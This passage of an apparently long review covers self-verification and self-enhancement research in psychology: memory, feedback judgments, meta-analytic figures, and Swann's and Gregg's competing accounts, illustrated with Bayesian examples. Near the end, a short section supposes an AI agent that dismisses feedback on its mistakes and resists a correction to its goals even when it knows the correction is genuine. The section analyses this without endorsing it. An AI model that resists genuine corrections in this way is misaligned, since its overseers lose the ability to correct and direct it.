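Another complication is that people can be poor at remembering criticism that threatens them. In *On the Self-Protective Nature of Inconsistency-Negativity Management* (2000), Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Green had participants read descriptions of behavior that referred either to themselves or to a stranger named Chris. Some behaviors concerned traits that most people consider central to who they are, such as trustworthiness and kindness, while others concerned less important traits, such as modesty. In a surprise test, participants had trouble recalling untrustworthy or unkind behaviors attributed to themselves, but had less trouble when the behaviors were attributed to Chris. Sedikides and Green call this mnemic neglect.

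Most people think they are trustworthy, so the forgotten behaviors were both unflattering and inconsistent with participants' self-views. In a 2004 article, Sedikides and Green compared these two explanations and concluded that people forgot the behaviors because they were negative. If so, people with negative self-views should also forget criticism that confirms those views, which is the opposite of what Swann and Read found. Kwang and Swann excluded this article too, because it lacked the data they needed, so their recall figure omits one of the most direct challenges to it.

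Two later findings narrow the conflict. Green, Sedikides and Gregg found in 2008 that people who failed to recall threatening behaviors could still recognize them, so they had stored the criticism but did not recall it unprompted. Jo Saunders reported in 2011 that mnemic neglect reversed in people with symptoms of depression, who recalled more of the threatening material. Self-confirming memory predicts this for people with low opinions of themselves, but a low mood can also make unhappy material easier to recall, whatever a person's self-view.

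### Remembering one's own past

The studies so far tested memory for what other people said. People also remember their own past feelings and beliefs, usually with no record to check. Christensen, Wood and Barrett (2003), in *Remembering Everyday Experience Through the Prism of Self-Esteem*, had participants record their feelings repeatedly during daily life and later asked them to remember how they had felt. Compared with the records, their memories were biased in the direction of their self-esteem. Because the researchers had reports from the time, they could detect distortion that ordinary reminiscence would not reveal.

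Michael Ross offered an explanation for such errors in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989). In his account, people work out what they used to be like by starting from what they are like now and asking whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume that an attribute is stable, they remember a past that resembles the present too closely. Americans asked about political issues in 1973 and again in 1982 tended to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones than they had been.

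When people expect change, the same process produces the opposite error, and they exaggerate how much they have changed. Michael Conway and Ross found in 1984 that students who took a study-skills course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. The course had not made them better students, but remembering a lower starting point allowed them to believe it had.

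A self-view can change despite this kind of memory error. The people in the political survey had changed their opinions but did not remember doing so. Political opinions are closer to goals than traits such as likability are, so it is at least plausible that someone whose aims had shifted over the years would sincerely report that those aims had always been the same.

### Deciding what to believe

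There is much more evidence that people disbelieve feedback that contradicts their self-view than that they forget it. Of the 45 studies of thought processes that Kwang and Swann list, 41 measured either how accurate people found the feedback or what they thought had caused a result, and only two measured attention or recall.

Swann cites Crary, Korman and Markus, who each found that participants accepted feedback as valid only if it fit their self-views. Shrauger and Lund (1975) found that people had more confidence in an evaluator's perceptiveness when the evaluator agreed with their self-views. Swann and three colleagues replicated this result in 1987 and also found that participants tended to attribute confirming feedback to their own characteristics and contradicting feedback to those of the evaluator. For example, someone with a low opinion of herself might attribute criticism to her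 own faults and praise to the evaluator's generosity.

Several studies that Swann cites have found that people overestimate how closely their friends' opinions match their own self-views, and such habits may be why. He also points out that these habits would be harmful if they worked too well. Someone who never notices what others really think of him will keep misjudging how to behave with them, and they may eventually give up on him.

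Doubting a contradiction isn't always a bias, however, and the credibility account starts from this point. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that she is disorganized, and a colleague whose judgments of this kind are right 70 percent of the time calls her organized. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that she is disorganized becomes

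(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

She should be a little less sure of her self-view but still think the colleague is probably wrong. Three such independent remarks would lower the figure to about 41 percent. But if she dismisses each remark completely and then forgets it, the third will have no more effect than the first. People can discount evidence and still change their minds eventually, as long as the evidence leaves some trace in belief or memory.

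### Measuring how self-views change

Since about 2022, several research groups have tried to measure how much of a trace feedback leaves. Many of their models build on a simple learning rule from the study of conditioning. If *S* is a person's current self-rating and *F* is the feedback, then

new *S* = *S* + α(*F* − *S*).

The difference *F* − *S* is the prediction error, which is how far the feedback was from what the person thought. The learning rate α, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of that difference the person accepts. Suppose someone rates their sociability at 30 out of 100 and receives feedback of 50. Their new self-rating is 36 if their learning rate is 0.3, and 31 if it is 0.05. Researchers cannot observe α directly, so they look for the value that best reproduces each person's series of answers.

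*Self-esteem instability in major depressive disorder* (2026) uses this rule to study what people expect of their own performance. Participants predicted their rank in a competition, received manipulated feedback about it, and predicted again. The researchers estimated a single sensitivity to feedback for each person. The basic model in *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* (2022) describes how people feel about themselves from moment to moment after others approve or disapprove of them, with a decay term that gives older surprises less influence than recent ones. *Brain mediators of biased social learning of self-perception in social anxiety disorder* (2023) uses two learning rates for each person, one for feedback that is better than how they currently feel about themselves and one for feedback that is worse.

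A test of self-verification needs separate learning rates for feedback that fits a person's self-view and feedback that does not, whereas separate rates for good and bad feedback can measure self-enhancement. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) comes close to such a test. Participants learned which traits belong to a social role, and in one of the models the learning rate depends on whether the feedback is closer to the participant's self-rating than their current estimate of the role is. In *Self-utility distance as a computational approach to understanding self-concept clarity* (2025), participants learned from feedback about the utility of traits, and the model that best described about 90 percent of them moved each new estimate back toward their existing self-concept. Participants in both studies were learning about something other than themselves, so the results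 show that a self-view influences other beliefs but do not measure how it resists revision.

In *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept*, García‐Arch, Sabio‐Albert and Fuentemilla (2025) studied changes in self-views themselves, measuring how far people moved their self-ratings toward the feedback rather than estimating a learning rate. They suspected that earlier studies of this type, which had concluded that people learn more from good news about themselves than from bad, had confused positive feedback with confirming feedback. In their first experiment, the odds that participants called an adjective self-descriptive were about 18 times higher for positive adjectives than for negative ones, so good news usually agreed with what participants already thought of themselves.

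To separate the two, their third experiment used equal numbers of each person's favorable and unfavorable judgments about themselves. The 45 students first said whether each trait described them, yes or no, and rated themselves on it from 1 to 100. They then saw what they believed was the average rating from three people who had listened to a recording of them, and rated themselves again. The researchers set the feedback between 1 and 15 points above or below each self-rating and counted it as fitting if it supported the yes-or-no answer. If a student had said she was not sociable and rated herself 30, feedback of 22 fit her self-view and 38 contradicted it.

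A fourth experiment repeated the procedure with 40 students who rated someone else's personality. The table shows the average number of points that ratings moved toward the feedback. Negative numbers mean that ratings moved away from it. The figures for ratings of other people are the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals.

| Feedback | Own traits | Another person's traits |
|---|---|---|
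| Fits, favorable | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Fits, unfavorable | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Contradicts, favorable | −0.3 | 4.2 |
| Contradicts, unfavorable | −3.9 | −1.6 |

Students changed their self-ratings in line with the feedback only when it fit their self-view. Praise that contradicted a negative self-view had no detectable effect, and criticism that contradicted a positive one made self-ratings more positive. The pattern had not changed significantly a day later, when the students who returned rated themselves again. Students judging someone else did accept praise that contradicted their first impression. Averaged over the four rows, ratings of another person moved about 3.2 points toward the feedback, compared with 1.1 for self-ratings, although these averages come from different students in separate experiments.

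The column for students' own traits may instead reflect a tendency to give more decisive answers the second time people rate themselves, whatever they have heard in between. Suppose that feedback moved every self-rating 1.1 points in its direction, and that all second ratings also shifted 3.2 points toward the student's original yes or no and 1.8 points in a flattering direction. Those three numbers reproduce all four averages. The match is exact because the statistical model behind the averages assumed that the effects of fit and favorability add together. To tell selective learning from a general shift, the researchers would have needed traits that students rated twice without feedback in between.

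"Fitting" feedback in this experiment also differed from confirmation in Swann's sense. The student who rated herself 30 learned that others rated her 22, even less sociable than she saw herself. Accepting this made her self-view more extreme instead of confirming it. García‐Arch and colleagues excluded anyone who scored high on a depression questionnaire, which probably removed some of the people with the most negative self-views. They studied only traits, and suggest that later work should include personal values.

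How much a self-view changes may also depend on how many other self-views rest on it. In *Learning About the Self* (2022), researchers mapped which traits people take to imply others, and gave 46 students feedback as they rated themselves. The students learned from positive feedback and dismissed negative feedback, but they changed their ratings less for traits with many implications. A student told that she is unintelligent would have to rethink more about herself than one told that she is unpunctual. The finding fits Swann's epistemic reason for self-verification.

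Findings in this area are not all consistent, and Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024) try to explain why in *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback*. *Negativity-bias in forming beliefs about own abilities* (2019) reports three experiments in which people learned most from negative feedback about their own performance, but learned equally from positive and negative feedback about someone else's. Because participants were still forming beliefs about their abilities during the experiments and did not yet hold them firmly, the result is weaker evidence against self-verification theory than against the idea that people always learn more from praise.

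## How strong the effect is and what causes it

Experiments with 20 or 30 people are too small to show how strong self-verification is, so Kwang and Swann combined the results of many studies statistically in a meta-analysis. They were testing a claim by Sedikides and Gregg (2008) that self-enhancement is the dominant motive, so they needed studies that had measured people's self-views and could separate self-enhancement from self-verification.

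Each effect is expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's responses that the effect accounts for, so .30 corresponds to 9 percent and .18 to about 3 percent. Larger studies counted for more in the averages.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Self-verification | Self-enhancement |
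|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of feedback | 38 | .30 | .18 |
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | .13 | .29 |
| Arguing with an evaluator | 1 | .47 | .00 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | .25 | .22 |
| Relationship quality, rejection unlikely | 5 | .19 | .05 |
| Relationship quality, rejection likely | 10 | .08 | .31 |

These figures contradict the claim that self-enhancement generally overrides self-verification. They also show that the self-verification effect is modest and that its strength depends on what researchers measure.

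The .13 effect for feelings comes largely from studies of how attracted people were to an evaluator or partner, where self-verification averaged .35. Without those studies, the effect falls to about .06, so people's reports of their own moods show almost no self-verification.

The type of question also mattered in feedback seeking. When people had to choose between two assessments, self-verification was stronger than self-enhancement (.32 against .18). When they rated how much they wanted each one, self-enhancement was stronger (.41 against .27). With ratings, people can say that they want both assessments instead of having to give one up.

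Kwang and Swann divided the relationship studies by whether an unfavorable opinion threatened the relationship. They counted rejection as likely in studies of dating couples and in marriage studies that measured overall worth or qualities such as warmth. Two studies of newlyweds by Neff and Karney contributed to both categories. Divorce was slightly less common when spouses agreed with people's views of their own specific traits (.14 and .17), but agreement about their overall worth made almost no difference (.03 and −.06). A man may find it easier to live with a wife who agrees that he is bad at sports than with one who agrees that he is worthless.

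### How much depends on the exclusions

Kwang and Swann had to omit 26 studies of judgments because they could not obtain the data needed to calculate both effects. This could bias the averages, since researchers often report results in less detail when they find no effect. Kwang and Swann then removed seven more studies that they thought did not test the two theories fairly. Removing these seven raised the average self-verification effect in judgments from .25 to .30 and left the self-enhancement effect almost unchanged.

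Some of these decisions are easy to defend. One excluded study, for example, had varied the mood of people's partners instead of giving anyone feedback. But two others had found no self-verification after controlling statistically for how well people expected to perform. Kwang and Swann argue that self-views work by shaping expectations, so controlling for expectations removes the effect under study. That is a good reason to leave these two studies out of an estimate of the effect's size, but they are still relevant to its cause. If expectations explain the whole effect, there is less reason to attribute it to a wish for confirmation.

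Critics could also object that Kwang and Swann removed a 50-person study by Rudich and Vallacher, in which the unfavorable evaluator also seemed likely to reject the participant. Kwang and Swann reason that someone who rejects you can't go on confirming your self-view. The study produced strong self-enhancement (.60) and the reverse of self-verification (−.62). Putting it back would change the feedback-seeking averages to .22 for self-verification and .23 for self-enhancement, reversing their order.

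The relationship results are also sensitive to single studies. Katz, Beach and Anderson (1996) found a self-enhancement effect of .65 in 265 people, but they measured how people thought their partners saw them, not how their partners actually saw them. Removing that study and one other lowered self-enhancement from .15 to .05 where rejection was unlikely. Where rejection was likely, all of the self-verification came from one study of 198 people with an effect of .88. Without it, the average would be about −.04. This would fit Kwang and Swann's argument better, since they expect self-verification to disappear when rejection is likely. However, they sorted the studies by risk of rejection after the results were known, so the distinction needs to be tested on new data.

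They left out a second study by Story because its results conflicted. The self-verification effect was .33 for recall, .24 for perceived accuracy and −.34 for attention. The only attention study they included showed an effect in the opposite direction. They also dropped four studies of how long people persisted at a task, since people may persist either because they enjoyed the feedback or because they want to disprove it. This left only one study of behavior toward others, with 24 people, which is too few to support any conclusion.

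The statistical tests make the comparisons look more certain than they are. Kwang and Swann treated each of the thousands of participants as a separate measurement of the difference between the two effects, although each study supplies only one. If each study counts once, the difference in feedback seeking is no larger than chance could easily produce. The differences for judgments, feelings and relationships are still larger than that. For perceived accuracy, they report that self-enhancement was stronger, but their final averages are .31 for self-enhancement and .33 for self-verification. The number of participants in that test matches the sample before exclusions, when the averages were .27 for self-enhancement and .20 for self-verification. The two effects on perceived accuracy therefore seem about equal.

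### The split between thought and feeling

In a 1975 review, Sidney Shrauger suggested that people judge feedback by whether it fits their self-view but react emotionally to whether it is flattering. Each study he reviewed had measured only one of these reactions, so differences in procedure between studies could have explained the contrast. Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, measured both in the same people.

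The researchers recruited 106 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social confidence. Each student read aloud from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later, the student received a handwritten note, prepared in advance, that described him or her as either socially confident or socially uneasy.

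The students then rated how accurate the note seemed, how good their mood was, and how much they liked the evaluator. Higher numbers mean more of each.

| Self-view and feedback | Accuracy (5–45) | Mood (0–89) | Attraction to evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, favorable | 32.5 | 67.1 | 12.9 |
| Positive, unfavorable | 10.5 | 55.1 | 7.0 |
| Negative, favorable | 20.6 | 59.9 | 12.9 |
| Negative, unfavorable | 29.2 | 52.0 | 10.1 |

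Students with negative self-views thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise, but the criticism still put them in a worse mood. The accuracy ratings give *e* ≈ 7 for the pull of enhancement and *v* ≈ 15 for the pull of verification, as defined before, while the mood scores give *e* ≈ 10 and *v* ≈ 2. The small *v* for mood could easily be due to chance. The results for attraction to the evaluator fell between those for accuracy and mood, perhaps because attraction depends on both how the evaluator makes people feel and how accurately the evaluator seems to judge them.

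The emotional effect also faded quickly. Among students who reported their mood before filling in the questionnaires about accuracy, mood scores were about 15 points higher after praise than after criticism. The gap was 5 points among those who filled in the questionnaires first. The order did not affect how students judged the note. Swann and colleagues propose that a fast emotional system registers whether a remark is threatening, while a slower one compares it with the person's memories of themselves. If so, a woman who feels hurt by a criticism today may still believe it next week, when the hurt has gone.

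*Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* (Jussim, Yen and Aiello, 1995) found broadly the same split in 172 people who received good or bad results on an anagram test. The feedback was about their performance rather than a stranger's impression of them, so the split does not seem to depend on the mirror procedure.

Two findings from the 1987 experiment weaken its support for self-verification theory. First, students' certainty about their self-views made no difference, although the theory predicts stronger effects in people who are more certain. Second, the two observers who watched the students speak rated those with negative self-views as less sociable and confident than the others. Students who called the unfavorable note accurate may therefore have been partly right, and they could have recognized its accuracy without wanting an unfavorable description.

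### Swann's evidence for a wish for coherence

In *The Trouble with Change* (1997), Swann argues that people who seek criticism do, at least in part, want it. He says the desire for evaluations that confirm one's self-view can override the desire for favorable ones. In his view, these people are protecting their sense that they know who they are. He distinguishes their behavior from masochism because they do not enjoy being criticized.

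Part of Swann's case comes from the 1990 experiments on rushed and distracted choices, which he reported with Gregory Hixon, Alan Stein-Seroussi and Daniel Gilbert in *The fleeting gleam of praise*. People with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavorable evaluator only when they could think it over. Swann adds that when the distraction ended, people switched to evaluators who confirmed their self-views. This makes it unlikely that the hurried and unhurried groups simply had different tastes.

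Hixon and Swann (1993) explain that people have to bring a self-view to mind before they can choose someone who agrees with it. Swann later added a final stage in which people, having compared the options with their self-view, weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each. They may then decide against the option that confirms their self-view.

However, the 1990 experiments do not show why people are drawn to remarks that match their self-views. People who compare a remark with their self-view learn both that it confirms the self-view and that it is probably true, and being rushed keeps them from learning either.

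To find out what attracted people to an evaluator, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler asked participants in *Why people self-verify* (1992) to talk into a tape recorder while choosing between a favorable and an unfavorable one. One group of raters sorted the recorded reasons into categories, and a second group scored the recordings on those categories. People with negative self-views chose the unfavorable evaluator for reasons related to verification rather than enhancement, while people with positive self-views chose the favorable one for both kinds of reason.

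The recordings also helped rule out some other explanations. Gregg, the theory's main critic, accepts that a wish to improve, to change the evaluator's mind or to find like-minded company is unlikely to explain the effect in general. But the published remarks do not clearly express a wish for coherence. One participant liked the favorable evaluation but doubted it was correct, and chose the unfavorable evaluator because that person "seems to know more about me". Another said the unfavorable evaluator better reflected their own view of themselves.

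Gregg notes that all three remarks Swann and his collaborators chose as illustrations mention accuracy, while only one mentions feeling at ease. He also questions the category they counted as a wish for coherence. To use it, raters had to infer that the speaker felt reassured about knowing himself, which is hard to hear in a recording. The article does not explain clearly how the researchers arrived at the categories, and possibly only one rater came up with the coherence category independently.

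Two findings from another 1992 article, by Swann, Richard Wenzlaff and Romin Tafarodi, seem to be better evidence of a motive. Depressed people chose to meet an unfavorable evaluator even when they could take part in an unrelated experiment instead. If they only wanted to avoid praise they didn't believe, the unrelated experiment would have worked just as well. After receiving generally flattering feedback, they were also more likely to ask about their weaknesses than their strengths. But they may have been curious about themselves, and someone who doesn't believe the praise she has just received has an obvious reason to ask what the evaluator missed.

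### Gregg's alternative

Gregg points out that people often do things they don't want to do. They give up evenings to do paperwork they would rather avoid, and it would be a mistake to infer that they want to do it. He thinks self-verification researchers make a similar inference when they conclude that people who choose criticism desire confirmation. Sedikides and Gregg give the same warning about self-enhancement, since people may habitually rate themselves above others for reasons other than a wish to feel superior.

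Gregg's alternative is the credibility account, which he calls raison oblige theory, after *noblesse oblige*. Just as rank is supposed to impose duties, reason obliges people to accept some unwelcome beliefs and forbids them some pleasant ones. His example is a duckling who longs to be a swan but is sure that he is ugly. One neighbor thinks he is beautiful and another thinks he is ugly. The duckling would love the first neighbor to be right but can't believe it, so he expects to learn nothing from that neighbor. If he wants information about himself, he will go to the second one.

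A calculation shows how this could work without any wish for confirmation. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that she is disorganized. She meets two strangers, each equally likely to be a good judge of people, who is right 90 percent of the time, or someone who guesses at random. The first stranger calls her disorganized and the second calls her organized. Given what she believes, the probability that a good judge would call her disorganized is

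0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose one stranger confirms a woman's self-view and a second contradicts it, and each is equally likely to be a good judge or a guesser. A good judge would confirm her self-view with a probability of 0.82, and a guesser with a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first stranger is a good judge rises from 50 percent to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. For the second stranger, it falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26 percent. If she wants to know more about herself, she should talk to the first. *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources* describes how a desire for accuracy can lead to self-verification in this way, because people doubt the source of feedback that contradicts a self-view.

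The credibility account explains much of the evidence for self-verification. Hurried people have no time to ask whether praise is true, so they respond to how pleasant it is. People who are surer of a self-view have more reason to doubt feedback that contradicts it. In several studies, including Giesler and colleagues' study of clinical depression, how accurate people thought the feedback was accounted for their choices, which fits the account. Swann would reply that confirming feedback seems accurate because people want coherence. Gregg considers this extra motive unnecessary, because anyone who holds a belief will find agreement with it more credible.

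He also argues that a frustrated motive should affect how people feel. Criticism should distress people with negative self-views less than it distresses others, because it confirms what they believe. The 1987 experiment found no reliable difference of this kind in mood.

Gregg focuses on Swann's epistemic reason for self-verification and mostly sets aside the pragmatic one, which is about getting along smoothly with others, so his account is less complete for marriages than for laboratory choices. He suggests that people correct a spouse's mistaken opinion because it seems wrong to leave someone deluded, and that a partner who understands you will feel closer almost by definition. Neither suggestion explains very well why people would be more likely to divorce a spouse who thinks too highly of them. The strain of living up to that opinion might explain it, even if people have no wish to preserve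 an identity.

### Do people want the criticism to be true?

In two studies, Gregg and Wendy de Waal-Andrews asked people directly what they wanted. In the first, 179 participants, mostly female students, completed a self-esteem questionnaire and then imagined receiving four flattering and four critical statements about their personality as a whole. They rated on seven-point scales how they would feel, how believable the statements would be, and how much they would want them to be true.

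People with lower self-esteem found criticism more plausible and praise less plausible, with correlations of about .4. But they expected to like criticism slightly less, and were slightly less keen for it to be true, with correlations of about .2. They also expected feedback to do more to disturb their sense of who they were, whether it was favorable or not. Self-verification theory predicts this only for feedback that contradicts people's views of themselves.

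The second study asked 141 high school students and parents how they saw either their attractiveness or their intelligence. They then read about an imaginary person called Chris, who agreed or disagreed with their self-view. Those with negative self-views again found criticism more believable and praise less so (about .5). Self-views were not reliably related to wanting to spend more time with Chris or wanting Chris to be right. Everyone tended to want flattering opinions to be true and critical ones to be false.

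Gregg acknowledges that participants only imagined the feedback, and that he inferred the role of plausibility without testing it directly. He argues that if the wish for confirmation is strong enough to control people's choices, some trace of it should appear when they imagine those choices. But people are often poor at predicting their reactions. Also, neither study selected participants the way Swann recommends for finding people with truly negative self-views. In the second study, only a quarter of those asked about their looks called themselves unattractive. If about half the sample answered that question, that is fewer than 20 people, and only some of them read criticism.

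Asking whether people want criticism to be true is also a flawed test of self-verification theory, which holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves. A woman can wish she were organized and still want her colleagues to know that she isn't. The question about spending time with Chris is a fairer test, and the lack of any relationship there does count against the theory. That result also conflicts with experiments in which people made choices they thought were real.

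Kwang and Swann published their review a year after Gregg's critique and did not cite it, but they addressed the argument about feelings. They saw no reason to treat people's feelings as a better guide than their choices to what they want. People may feel good about praise, even if they do not believe it, because it usually brings jobs, friends and respect. Ashokkumar and Swann later pointed to signs of unease that mood questionnaires can miss. They cited a 2005 study by Joanne Wood and colleagues, in which people with low self-esteem reported anxiety after imagining or experiencing success, and the blood pressure results of Ayduk and colleagues.

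This evidence counters the claim that contradiction has no emotional effect, but it does not show what causes the effect. Gregg had already considered an unpublished experiment by Elizabeth Pinel and Swann in which believable praise made people with negative self-views anxious. He suggested that the participants were distressed to find they could not accept good news. Fear of disappointing an admirer would also produce this anxiety.

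### Changing the source of the feedback

A better test would vary the credibility of the feedback without changing the self-view, as Szumowska, Wójcik and colleagues (2022) did in *Says Who?*, which reports two preregistered studies with 342 adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*, participants had either positive or negative views of their social skills, and either a student or an experienced psychologist gave them feedback that contradicted those views.

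In two studies, participants preferred feedback that confirmed their view of themselves when it came from a student. When it came from a psychologist, the preference disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. The second study also found that the result depended on how much authority people gave to psychologists and to their own judgment.

The earlier calculation gives a similar result. If the woman knew beforehand that the second stranger was 95 percent likely to be a good judge, the stranger's disagreement would lower that figure only to about 87 percent. She would then learn more from this stranger's disagreement than from the agreement of someone she knew nothing about.

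This is the most direct evidence on the dispute, and it favors credibility. People may still wish for coherence, because a strong interest in an expert's opinion could outweigh that wish without removing it. Szumowska and colleagues conclude only that credibility "often drives" the effect. Swann describes the wish for confirmation as one motive among several, so his view is compatible with the broader argument in Science in Poland's *Me, myself and I* that people could never change their opinion of themselves if this wish explained everything.

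The two positions were also closer at the start than the later dispute suggests. In 1987, Swann and colleagues wrote that people seek confirming information because the way they think makes it seem especially trustworthy and accurate. Gregg could accept almost all of that. The dispute is now over whether people would still prefer confirming information if they found contradicting information equally believable. Szumowska and colleagues made contradicting feedback more credible in general, but did not make the two kinds equally credible to each person, so their studies cannot settle this.

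### What each cause would mean for a machine

The calculation about the two strangers requires only a belief about oneself, a way of using it to judge sources, and a tendency to rely on the sources that seem more reliable. It doesn't include comfort, fear or a wish to stay the same. If credibility is enough to explain self-verification in people, a system with no desire for coherence could show the same behavior. For example, an agent that describes itself as a thorough reviewer might trust a note praising its thoroughness and dismiss one listing its mistakes. This doesn't establish whether language models actually weigh information this way.

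If self-verification in people requires a motive, we can infer much less about machines from the human evidence. Swann attributes the motive to people's need to feel secure and keep their relationships going. A machine may have no comparable need, so researchers would have to show that something in it plays the same role before they could expect the same result.

The credibility account also applies more easily to traits than to goals. Evidence can make "I am thorough" more or less believable, but an instruction to favor one region is neither true nor false, so an agent cannot find it implausible in the same sense. The agent could still doubt that the instruction came from the director, or treat "I put small organizations first" as a fact about itself and conclude that the instruction must be a mistake. The experiments on people concern traits and abilities, and do not show how often anyone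 reasons about goals this way.

The two causes would also lead to different responses to correction. An agent that resists a correction because the correction seems unreliable should accept it once the source is clearly trustworthy. If the agent still resists a correction it acknowledges is genuine and correct, doubts about credibility cannot explain the resistance.

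## How people resist correction of a self-view, and how self-views change

When someone who thinks of herself as easygoing hears a friend call her bossy, she can let the remark pass or object. She might ask for an example, or she might let everyone else choose the film that evening, which would give her new evidence against the remark. In the 1980s, Swann and his collaborators studied when people defend a self-view like this, and what happens to it when they can't.

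### Answering back

In 1982, Swann and Hill studied people who thought of themselves as either dominant or submissive. Each played a game with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, and the two took turns as leader and assistant. During a break, the experimenter asked them to decide who would lead next. The partner then told some participants that they seemed dominant and others that they seemed submissive.

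Participants mostly let the partner's remark stand when it matched how they saw themselves, but resisted it strongly when it didn't. According to Swann, people who thought they were dominant became especially dominant after the partner called them submissive, and people who thought they were submissive became especially submissive after being called dominant.

Only some participants had the chance to respond to the partner. Everyone then rated their own dominance again. Self-ratings barely changed among those who could reject a mistaken remark, but moved toward what the partner had said among those who could not.

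Answering back may have protected the self-view for several reasons. It may have given people time to think of counterexamples, or the partner may have seemed to back down. People who had protested aloud may also have been embarrassed to agree with the remark on a questionnaire. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers another possible explanation, that people learn about themselves partly by watching what they do. On this view, a man who has just taken over the game has a recent example of his own dominance, even though he took over only because someone had called him submissive.

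People who cannot dispute feedback when they receive it may do so later. Brooks, Swann and Mehta report in *Reasserting the self* (2011) that blocking people's self-verifying behavior leads them to compensate with more of it. If so, some of the change that Swann and Hill measured might not have lasted beyond the participants' next conversation.

Kaufman's (1989) master's thesis, *Toward a Resolution of Self-Enhancement and Self-Consistency Processes*, partly repeated the experiment and did not get the same result. The participants were 80 female students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a dominance questionnaire. Before the game, each read a fake letter, supposedly from Princeton psychologists, claiming that either dominant or submissive people are more successful. After the game, her partner called her dominant or submissive, and she had a minute to respond.

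The students' resistance did not detectably depend on how dominant they had originally considered themselves. They tended to resist being credited with whichever trait the letter had disparaged, although this result was weak (*p* < .10). Their self-ratings moved toward the partner's remark, even though they all had a chance to dispute it. But students who had started out thinking they were dominant still rated themselves as clearly more dominant than the other students rated themselves.

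Kaufman had also dropped the step in which the players chose the next leader. She suspected that submissive people in the original experiment had objected to being called dominant because they feared having to lead. Her suspicion is reasonable and resembles Swann's own pragmatic reason for self-verification. But she added the letter and removed the leadership step in the same experiment, so we can't tell which change mattered. Her results do suggest that people defend a self-view less when they have just learned that the opposite trait is better, or when the label has no practical consequences.

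### Being sure

Some people in the 1982 experiment resisted more than others, and Swann and Ely (1984) suspected that self-certainty explained the difference. They arranged interviews in which the interviewer had the wrong idea about how extraverted the other person was. The interviewers asked questions that fit their expectations, so one who expected an extravert might ask, "Do you like to go to lively parties?"

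People who were unsure of their self-views generally gave the answers the interviewer wanted, but only when the interviewer was very confident. People who were sure of their self-views resisted the questions no matter how confident the interviewer was, and the interviewers eventually changed their minds.

Swann and Ely varied the interviewers' confidence, but not how certain the interviewees were about themselves. Someone may be sure she is an introvert because she has left parties early for twenty years. When she says she doesn't enjoy lively parties, she may simply be giving a correct answer, which requires no wish to protect her identity. Someone who is unsure how extraverted she is may like some parties and not others, so she can honestly agree with a question that leans either way.

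Swann expects that people will sometimes drop a self-view they are unsure of after a single piece of contradicting feedback. People who are sure of a self-view will work to discredit the feedback, and some with a firmly held low opinion of themselves may even perform badly to protect that opinion. In principle, a person could be so certain that she wouldn't bother to argue, but Swann wrote in 1987 that he and his colleagues had not yet met such a participant.

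### Having someone who agrees

Swann and Predmore (1985) tested whether other people can help keep a self-view in place. They recruited couples who had been together for 18 months on average and asked one member of each couple to describe the other. These descriptions agreed moderately with the other person's self-view (a correlation of .41), so the researchers could separate partners who largely shared the self-view from those who shared it less.

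The person whose partner had described them then took a fake personality test and went into a room where either their partner or a stranger was waiting. The experimenter brought in results that contradicted the person's self-view and left the two alone for five minutes. Afterwards, the person rated themselves again.

The test results had relatively little effect on people who had spent the five minutes with a partner who shared their self-view. Those who had been with a stranger changed their self-views toward the results. Partners who shared the self-view less also reduced the effect somewhat, perhaps because even they agreed with it to some extent. People with low self-esteem received favorable results, and a partner who shared their low opinion of themselves reduced the effect of those results as much as a partner who shared a high opinion reduced the effect of unfavorable results on people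 with high self-esteem.

Swann calls such partners "accomplices", but they may not have intended to preserve anyone's self-view. A partner who thinks a test result is wrong will probably say so, and the person tested has good reason to listen, since someone who has known her for 18 months is likely to have a more accurate view of her than a short test can give.

The woman in the earlier example can still go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. She was 90 percent sure that she was disorganized, and her certainty fell to 79 percent after a colleague called her organized. Suppose her husband, who is right about such things 80 percent of the time, now says that she is disorganized. If she treats his opinion as new evidence, her certainty rises to about 94 percent, higher than it was at the start. But she has known his opinion for years, and it is part of the reason she was 90 percent sure.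 If she counts it again each time he repeats it, she will become surer without learning anything. He would be giving her new information only if he told her something about the colleague's judgment or about events she hadn't considered.

### New roles and therapy

Swann argues that for a self-view to change lastingly, people have to reorganize how they see themselves, and those around them have to start treating them in ways that support the new view. He thinks this most often begins when others suddenly behave differently toward someone, as when a child becomes an adolescent, a single person marries or a graduate student joins the faculty. The new professor finds that students take notes when she speaks and colleagues ask for her opinion. It is much harder for her to dismiss the way everyone treats her every day than a single compliment.

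A person can also try to change a self-view that keeps her from something she wants, often with a therapist's help. Swann describes a woman who learns in therapy to take pride in her strengths and then goes home to a husband who is contemptuous of her. He may press her to go back to her old self or to leave therapy. The experiment with couples lends this some support, but it lasted minutes and tested only whether a partner can weaken the effect of a single piece of feedback, not whether partners can undo months of therapy.

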